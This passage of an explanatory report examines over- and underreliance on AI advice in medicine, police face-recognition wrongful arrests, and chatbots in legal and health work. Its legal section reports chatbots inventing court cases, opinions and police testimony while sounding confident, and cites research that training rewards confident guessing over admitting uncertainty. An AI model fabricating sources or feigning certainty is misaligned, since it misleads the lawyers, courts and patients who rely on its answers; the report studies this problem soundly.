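In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. In 29 others, correct advice corrected an expert's mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent (19 happened with the countdown and 19 without), but it seemed to make them worse. The average distance from the true percentage in these cases was about 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it. Thirty-eight cases are too few to be sure of this, but across all the images, experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. More experienced experts moved less.

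Even so, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. A hurried pathologist therefore had good reason to rely on it, though not equally for every image.

There is less evidence on the effect of fluent output. Chatbots sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, and people usually take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Sánchez considers it plausible that this strengthens automation bias but found no direct test. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, reports that the format of a model's advice had a large effect. This shows that presentation matters, but not that fluency makes people accept errors. The problem is also not specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy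 about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from a machine.

A record of good performance ought to lower vigilance, since people who check many outputs and find no errors learn that checking is a waste of time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to count as a record. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so there is no way to tell whether they affected later behaviour.

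People's existing opinions of AI had a clearer effect. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Scepticism was unusually useful in this task because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so the finding does not show that sceptics are generally better at this work.

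Long use of a system may also weaken the skills people need to check it. When working without AI, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards, according to Sánchez. These figures compare the three months before with the three months after, and the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, a reliable system would make people's checks less effective as well as less frequent.

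### When people trust too little

People also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

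Some of the physicians probably ignored good advice, but Goh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and there are other explanations for the result. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when the model worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and a physician with an hour for six cases may well leave some out.

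The result also doesn't hold for every task, even with the same model. In a later trial of GPT-4, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care instead of making diagnoses. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that access to the model raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

A trial of a newer model shows underreliance more directly. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer, saw the model's suggestion, and could then revise. Their final top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5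 alone.

The doctors answered twice, so the researchers could see whether they followed each suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. The doctor accepted the correction in 85 and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion.

The better model therefore helped much more than GPT-4 had in Goh's trial, but doctors still did not use about half of its useful corrections. The trials also differed in other ways. The kidney doctors had no other reference sources, and they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. In a third trial, by Everett and colleagues (summarised by Bentegeac and colleagues), doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, and 85% and 82% with two ways of working with AI. The AI alone scored 90%. The same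 pattern appears outside medicine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from many experiments that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Measuring both errors together

Overreliance can be measured as the share of wrong outputs a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right outputs the person rejects. Either figure alone can mislead. Suppose three people each review 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong, and that rejecting a right output leads to a wrong answer while rejecting a wrong one leads to a right answer.

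| Reviewer | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |
| Rejects half at random | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50 |
| Checks carefully | 2 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 5 |

If a study measured only overreliance, the second reviewer would appear twice as good as the first, despite making five times as many errors.

Something similar happened in the annotation experiment. Bengio and colleagues cite its finding that people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correction took extra effort, but the same people also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those without the extra work, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The added effort seems to have made people less inclined to change any figure, right or wrong, without lowering their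 overall accuracy.

It also matters which cases a rate covers. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. Experts could make this error only if they started out right and then saw a wrong estimate, so the rate among those cases must be higher. The kidney trial's figure of one spoiled answer in 69 has the same weakness. The 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where the model agreed, so the figure is only weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice.

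When the output is a number, people can accept it partially, so researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues' experts averaged 0.51 on a closely related measure. This average doesn't show whether they should have moved, so comparing the weight people give to good and bad advice is more informative. The experts gave less weight to poor estimates but still moved towards them.

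Peh and colleagues propose using signal detection theory to score how people check a system's outputs. It measures separately how well someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they accept outputs in general. The distinction matters for reducing misuse because a warning might make the kidney doctors more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. They would then probably have turned down even more of the 178 correct suggestions. Taib's mammogram readers, however, might have caught more cancers if they had been more suspicious when the software flagged nothing. A hospital may reasonably decide that a missed cancer is worse than several needless recalls, but it needs both error rates to know how many needless recalls it is accepting.

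## Police face recognition: when a lead is treated as proof

A wrong suggestion about a mammogram misleads one radiologist. In a police investigation, one wrong suggestion can mislead an officer, then a witness and then a judge, and each of them will seem to confirm it. This has happened with face recognition, which detectives use to put a name to a stranger in a photo. (Its use to watch crowds raises other problems.)

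The arrest of Robert Dwayne Dillon illustrates every stage. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nearly ten months later, police arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and Dillon is suing. Most of the detail about his case comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing by his lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

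### From a photo to a list of names

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the person police want to identify. It shows roughly what the culprit looked like, usually from one angle. Poor lighting, low resolution and an awkward angle each make a search less reliable. Dillon's lawyers believe that the probe images in his case were phone photos an officer took of a computer screen playing the security footage. The culprit's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

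Face recognition software converts a face into a template, a numerical code for its features, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database, typically of mugshots and driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a score for how similar the two templates are. A score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the photos show the same person, because the score doesn't account for how many other people would also have scored 93%.

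The system then lists the highest-scoring candidates in order, sometimes dozens or hundreds. At most one is the culprit, and he may be far down the list. If the system applies no minimum score, somebody will always be at the top. When the culprit isn't in the database, that person is the innocent one whom the software rates as most like him.

### The arithmetic of large databases

A minimum score, or threshold, helps, but not as much as one might expect. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that still pass the threshold. Suppose it is one in a million, which sounds negligible. A search of ten million photos makes ten million comparisons, so police should expect about ten false matches:

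Expected false matches = false-match rate × number of photos searched

| Photos searched | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right, if the search also finds the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 2.5% |

The last row is the size of FACES, a database run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida. In 2022 it held over 38.5 million images, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search it. The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, and the real rate depends on the software, the threshold and the photo. The figures in the right-hand column are also optimistic, because every match is wrong if the culprit isn't in the database.

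A stricter threshold would reduce false matches. At a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of ten million photos would produce a false match only about once in a hundred searches. As with the sepsis alerts, a stricter threshold would also miss more true cases, mostly culprits whose probe image is poor. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) contrasts policing with medicine, where such trade-offs are explicit.

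A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also makes a wrong match harder to recognise. In a search of a thousand photos, the innocent person who looks most like the culprit may resemble him only vaguely. In a search of 38 million, there is probably someone whom the culprit's own neighbours might mistake for him.

Face recognition software can be very accurate with good portrait photos of people who are in the database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the main public tests, reported in 2018 that the best algorithms missed a matching entry among 12 million people in fewer than 0.2% of such searches, and algorithms have improved since. That result is little evidence that a search will be reliable when the image is a phone photo of a screen and the person shown may not be in the database.

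James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, gave a very different figure. He said that if his officers used the technology by itself to identify someone, it would misidentify "96 percent of the time". The quotation appears in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. This was a practitioner's estimate, not a test result, but the two figures don't contradict each other. Software can be excellent at finding a person who is in the database and still name the wrong person most of the time when the pictures are grainy and the database is huge. In a brief to an Ohio court, NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, also cites research on whether blur and low resolution affect some demographic groups more than others.

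### From a list to an arrest

Someone usually looks through the candidates before passing on a name, but their approval shows only that the two photos also look alike to a human. Reviewers can miss lookalikes because strangers' faces are hard to compare. According to Dillon's lawyers, even professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time on simulated tasks.

In Dillon's case, James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the search for the Jacksonville Beach police. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, recorded that Walters had reported Dillon as "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe that Walters did not mention how many other candidates there were, how they had scored, or that the result was only a lead. O'Connell received one name and a high score, a combination that invites automation bias.

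O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell said he was convinced anyway.

In January 2024 another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. She had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him by sight as a regular customer.

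The manager's certainty is weaker confirmation than it looks. In a line-up, police place the suspect's photo among "fillers", photos of people they know to be innocent, chosen because they resemble the suspect. Dillon was in the line-up because software had picked him out for his likeness to the culprit. He therefore probably resembled the man the manager remembered more than the other five did, whether or not he was guilty.

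As a rough example, suppose a suspect has a 9% chance of being guilty, as in the ten-million row of the table, and a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when his photo is in the line-up. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, and being picked would raise the chance of guilt from 9% to 44%. If an innocent suspect were a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, being picked would raise it only to about 12%, even though the officer would see the same confident witness pointing at a photo.

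The last check is the judge, who relies on the officer's written account to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime. In the warrant application, O'Connell gave the 93% figure and noted that the manager had picked the same man as the software. Her choice seemed to be independent evidence, although it largely repeated the software's match.

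The lawyers allege that O'Connell left out Dillon's denial, the scar, the images' poor quality and the manager's remark that the culprit was a regular, which would have been odd for Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. He also left out a search of number-plate cameras that found neither of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side. Cameras can miss cars, so this didn't prove that Dillon was at home, but a judge would surely have wanted to know about it.

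A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. The deputy who came to Dillon's door on 26 August belonged to yet another agency and told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

### What courts have decided so far

A federal judge in Kentucky recently addressed the central question in a case described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on a face recognition match.

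In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also found that, at this stage, Kilmer does not have qualified immunity, which protects US officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

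The court ruled on the legal principle, but the facts are still allegations, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts are free to disagree with the ruling.

The ruling leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, over a carjacking in February 2023. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge called her arrest and ten hours in jail troubling but dismissed her suit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. Woodruff's arrest followed a line-up as well as a face search, whereas Osorio says that Kilmer had only the match. If the line-up was part of the difference, then a line-up can protect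 an officer in court even when it adds almost nothing as evidence.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in the spring of 2025. A face search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint that July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and then more time in custody in North Dakota. She got out on Christmas Eve, when her lawyer produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles from the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

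Lipps is suing the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the description of the woman on the footage. She also alleges that he searched with the photo on the fake ID instead of the footage and did not disclose this. If he did use the ID photo, even a correct match might have shown only whose face was on the card, not who carried it into the bank.

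Her suit also alleges that the police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the search results insufficient on their own to support charges. If that is right, two departments had the same output and only one treated it as proof, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

### How many people this has happened to

In April 2026, ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* counted Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after police relied on face recognition. By July, Dillon's lawyers put the number at 15. In more than half of those cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

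The lawyers' named examples omit Osorio and a man called Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a false match. Adding these two brings the public total to at least 16. That total excludes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville officers arrested over a small drug sale in 2015 and who maintained that the match was false. A court denied him the evidence he needed to challenge it.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because cases take years to become public. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail, but the press did not report it until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Other people may never find out that a face search was involved, so they can't dispute the match. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that a police report may state only that officers identified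 a suspect after reviewing footage and investigating further, with no mention of the software.

There is no reliable error rate either. Calculating one would require knowing how many searches police run and how many lead them to the right person, which a list of wrongful arrests doesn't show.

### The case for using it as a lead

Police can reasonably argue for keeping the tool because it can give investigators a name when they have none. Before the face search, O'Connell had questioned staff and gone through booking photos and the local sex offender register without finding a suspect. A 9% chance of guilt, like a medical alert that is probably wrong, can justify a simple check, such as looking up where someone's car was that day, but not an arrest.

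This argument holds only if the checks are quick and do little harm, and if officers are willing to drop the lead when a check contradicts it. If a search returns ten names, detectives may also look into the movements of at least nine innocent people. Many people would accept that for a serious crime, but it is harder to justify for a fifty-dollar drug sale like the one Lynch was charged with.

Sixteen wrongful arrests might also be few compared with the crimes that face searches have helped to solve, but supporters can't show that the benefits outweigh the harm without figures for successful searches. The people who came forward lost months of freedom over errors that ordinary police work would probably have caught.

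### Why "lead only" policies failed

At least two of the three arrests happened under policies that should have prevented them. When Jacksonville Beach police arrested Dillon, their written policy described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the department's own view of who the person was, not solely on the results. Florence's police had a similar policy, according to Osorio. Lipps alleges that Fargo had none at the time.

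The simplest explanation is that the Jacksonville Beach policy told officers not to treat a face recognition result as proof but didn't tell them what to do next. Dillon's lawyers point out that it set no standard for the probe image, did not define corroboration and did not require a supervisor to review the warrant application. An officer could fairly conclude that a line-up counted as the department's own identification. On that reading, O'Connell broke no rule by using a line-up, although he may have broken other rules by what he left out of the application.

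Police misuse of face recognition may owe less to ignorance of the rules than one would expect. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes Killinger's complaint, which says the officer who arrested him accepted full responsibility and testified that an arrest based on face recognition needed corroboration, of which there was none. The officer may have learned of this requirement only after the arrest. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that Killinger's claim against the city depends largely on whether it trained its officers properly. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, connects police reliance on AI with "cognitive surrender", roughly the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking. An officer with that habit could know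 that a match needs corroboration and still not look for any.

The work is also divided among agencies, which lets each one treat checking the lead as someone else's job. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the Pinellas sheriff's office says that results are "never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that liability rests solely with an officer who treats a result as grounds for arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that prosecutors decide whether to pursue a warrant. In Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, Jacksonville sheriff T.K. Waters says he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. But according to O'Connell's notes, a sergeant in Waters' own office reported the "93% match".

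The Pinellas office has a point, since O'Connell had several warnings that Dillon was the wrong man. But the way the result was presented probably mattered too. If results are never matches, an agency could forbid its staff to call them matches, withhold the percentage, and send the whole list of candidates with a note on the quality of the photo. An officer who received thirty names would be much less easily convinced by any one of them.

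### Corroboration and disclosure

Detroit and Indiana now bar police from arresting someone based only on a face search followed by a line-up. Detroit tightened its practice after the arrests of Woodruff and one other person, and in 2024 it paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his suit. Detroit's rule would have prevented Dillon's arrest if, as his lawyers say, the police had no other evidence that he was the man.

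To corroborate a face recognition match, police need evidence that would not point to the suspect if he merely looked like the culprit. Phone location data, fingerprints and payment records meet this standard, but a line-up or an officer's own comparison of two photos does not, because both rely on appearance. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man in the McDonald's had ordered through an app or online, so the restaurant's records might have led police to that man's account. Police should also look for such evidence before holding a line-up, because a witness who picks out the wrong face may go on remembering it as the culprit's.

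Under such a rule, police would have to let some guilty people go because they left no phone or payment record and the only evidence against them was a face match and a truthful witness. Dillon's case suggests that this drawback may often be smaller than it seems, because the police had several obvious enquiries left to make and made none of them in six months.

Disclosure rules would require officers to tell the judge about a face recognition search when they request a warrant. In Ohio, police investigating a murder obtained a warrant for the home of a man named Tolbert without mentioning that they had used face recognition. They found a gun that they claimed was the murder weapon, but the trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission. Prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Losing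 key evidence in a murder case gives police a strong reason to disclose the search next time.

But telling the judge that a search took place isn't enough. O'Connell disclosed the search, and the 93% figure probably made his application more persuasive. A useful rule would require the application to include the probe image, the number of candidates, how the officer chose among them and any evidence against the match. The application should also state whether the witness saw the suspect's photo only because of the search. Judges could then see that the second identification depended on the first.

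A legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes a special warrant for face recognition and notes that some states already limit the technology to serious or violent crimes. Requiring a judge's permission before a search would lead to fewer searches, and so fewer innocent people in the results, but an officer could still misread the results of an approved search.

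## Chatbots in legal work and health care

A detective who runs a face search has to follow department policy and usually persuade a judge before an arrest, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain or unpaid wages faces no such checks. General-purpose chatbots encourage use beyond the evidence because they answer almost any question, and they sound equally confident on the questions they handle well and the ones they handle badly. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, could not be used to answer questions about contract law. With a chatbot, the user has to judge whether it can handle the question and then check the answer, often without the knowledge to do either.

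Mistakes in legal work are fairly easy to study, because judges can look up citations and often publish decisions about false ones. Health advice mostly stays in private conversations, so the evidence comes from experiments and users who share their chat histories.

### How a chatbot invents a court case

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A typical US citation gives the names of the parties, a volume and page number in a series of law reports, the court and the year. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next, and it doesn't look anything up unless it is connected to a search tool. For a famous case, the correct citation appears so often in the training text that it is also the most likely continuation. For an obscure point of law, the model has no such citation to reproduce, but it has learned what citations look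 like, so it can produce believable party names and volume numbers for cases that don't exist.

Training may make this worse. In 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that standard training methods reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty, according to *OpenAI cracks AI's hallucination code* in the newsletter AI Sapiens. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Courts object far more to a fake citation than to a missing one, so the second scoring rule is much closer to what a lawyer needs.

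The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

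Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them partly for failing to correct the record. The original filing looks like inadvertent misuse, but defending the citations after a clear warning was much closer to deliberate misuse.

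### What the court records show

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system made up. He includes a few in which the AI use remained unconfirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, put it at 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October.

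The total has tripled in under ten months, but it grew by about five cases a day both before and after May. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or one researcher may be able to find only so many decisions. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without mistakes or with unnoticed ones.

Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill's count of entries involving lawyers rose from 4 for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where 64% of his entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. His list includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee writes that he knew of only two or three British cases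 in February 2025 and had expected better technology to mostly solve the problem by now.

Penalties vary widely. Among the US lawyers' entries that record a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest, from a case in Oregon, is just over $110,000 (some of these sums include the other side's legal fees). In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months after they passed off their errors as typing mistakes. A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a case described by Amir (2026) in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, the judge removed the lawyers on both sides.

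Courts tend to punish concealment more harshly than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit a mistake once they are caught than to check for mistakes beforehand.

Skipping the check doesn't seem a sensible way to save time, because a lawyer can find out whether a case exists in a minute or two. A radiologist who double-checks the software, by contrast, has to read the whole image again. Some of these lawyers probably didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, but that explanation has become less plausible after three years of headlines.

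### Who has to check

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced them. Some courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations too. The ABA Journal, a magazine for US lawyers, reports that the Seventh Circuit and a federal court in Mississippi have faulted lawyers for failing to notice fake citations from the other side. In a California case, the trial court missed fake citations. When a court misses them, an invented precedent can end up in a judgment, which later readers have good reason to trust.

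People also pick up invented material without meaning to use a chatbot. In November 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England admitted to citing a nonexistent case, which apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that the tools named in such incidents included the writing assistant Grammarly, so proofreading with such a tool also carries some risk.

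Chatbots can make up testimony as well as citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Checking the testimony would have meant going back to the trial record instead of a database of cases.

In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge "weep" and achieve the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists this among at least 25 cases in England and Wales affected by AI problems in 2026. The appeal judges upheld the four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.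 The officer knew what the tool was doing, so better knowledge of its limits would not have helped. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI to the court. That might deter some people, but it relies on them to be honest.

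### Tools that search first

Many newer tools search a database for documents that seem relevant and give them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented citations because the model can copy real ones from the documents.

Connecting a chatbot to a legal database reduces hallucinations, but many remain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with such databases hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the same questions. The researchers counted any answer that was false or not supported by the source it cited, so these figures include much more than invented cases.

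The paper tested products from 2024, and current ones are almost certainly better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that three legal research products and ChatGPT with web search all scored higher than a group of lawyers on legal research questions. But errors still reach the courts. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product that the owner of the legal database Westlaw sells to lawyers. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the US lawyers' entries, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those the tool was a product sold to lawyers.

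Even a very good tool leaves some risk, because a filing contains many citations. If each one has a 99% chance of being right, a brief with 20 of them has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The remaining errors are also harder to spot. A tool that searches may cite a real case that doesn't support the claim, and a lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this. The Ninth Circuit judges, quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". Reading every case is necessary, but it takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

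### The Oxford study of medical advice

Patients can't look up a diagnosis the way a lawyer can look up a case. The best-known evidence on how well patients do with chatbots is a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used any method they liked, and most chose a search engine.

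Working alone from the written scenarios, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, at about 56% for the models alone and 44% for people using them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users. The chatbots gave no advantage over other methods in choosing what to do next.

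One reason, the researchers found, was that participants often didn't know which details mattered and tended to give information bit by bit. Another was that small changes in wording could change the answer completely. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark room, which could have been fatal. In other conversations the chatbot gave the right diagnosis and the participant ignored it, much as the kidney doctors had turned down about half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

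A simplified calculation shows how a strong model can lead to such poor results. Suppose people give the model enough information 60% of the time, the model is right in 95% of those conversations, and people then settle on the right answer 60% of the time. If they never succeed otherwise, they end up right in 34% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). A perfect model would raise this only to 36%. With the original model, if people gave enough information 80% of the time and then settled on the right answer 80% of the time, they would be right in 61% of cases.

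Tests without users, such as exams, measure only the middle step, because a doctor has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in the question. Patients don't give chatbots questions prepared this way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing work the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors normally close it by taking a patient's history. In a 1975 study, the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

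Using a second language model to play the patient doesn't solve this either. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that simulated patients in the Oxford study did better than real people and behaved differently. It also notes that the human participants were acting out a script, and that someone actually in pain might describe it better or worse.

### Newer models and real patients

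The Oxford experiment used models from 2024, and today's are much more capable. No one seems to have repeated the whole experiment, including the comparison group, with newer models, but several later studies cover parts of it.

The most encouraging study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already dated when the study ended. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. In roughly three-quarters of cases, their top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later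 reported receiving from a clinician.

This is good evidence that design can fix much of the first human step, describing symptoms. Users didn't need training because the chatbot asked about their symptoms. Breda and colleagues also found its lists more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. The study did not test the last step, whether people understood the list and acted sensibly on it, and it assigned nobody to manage without AI.

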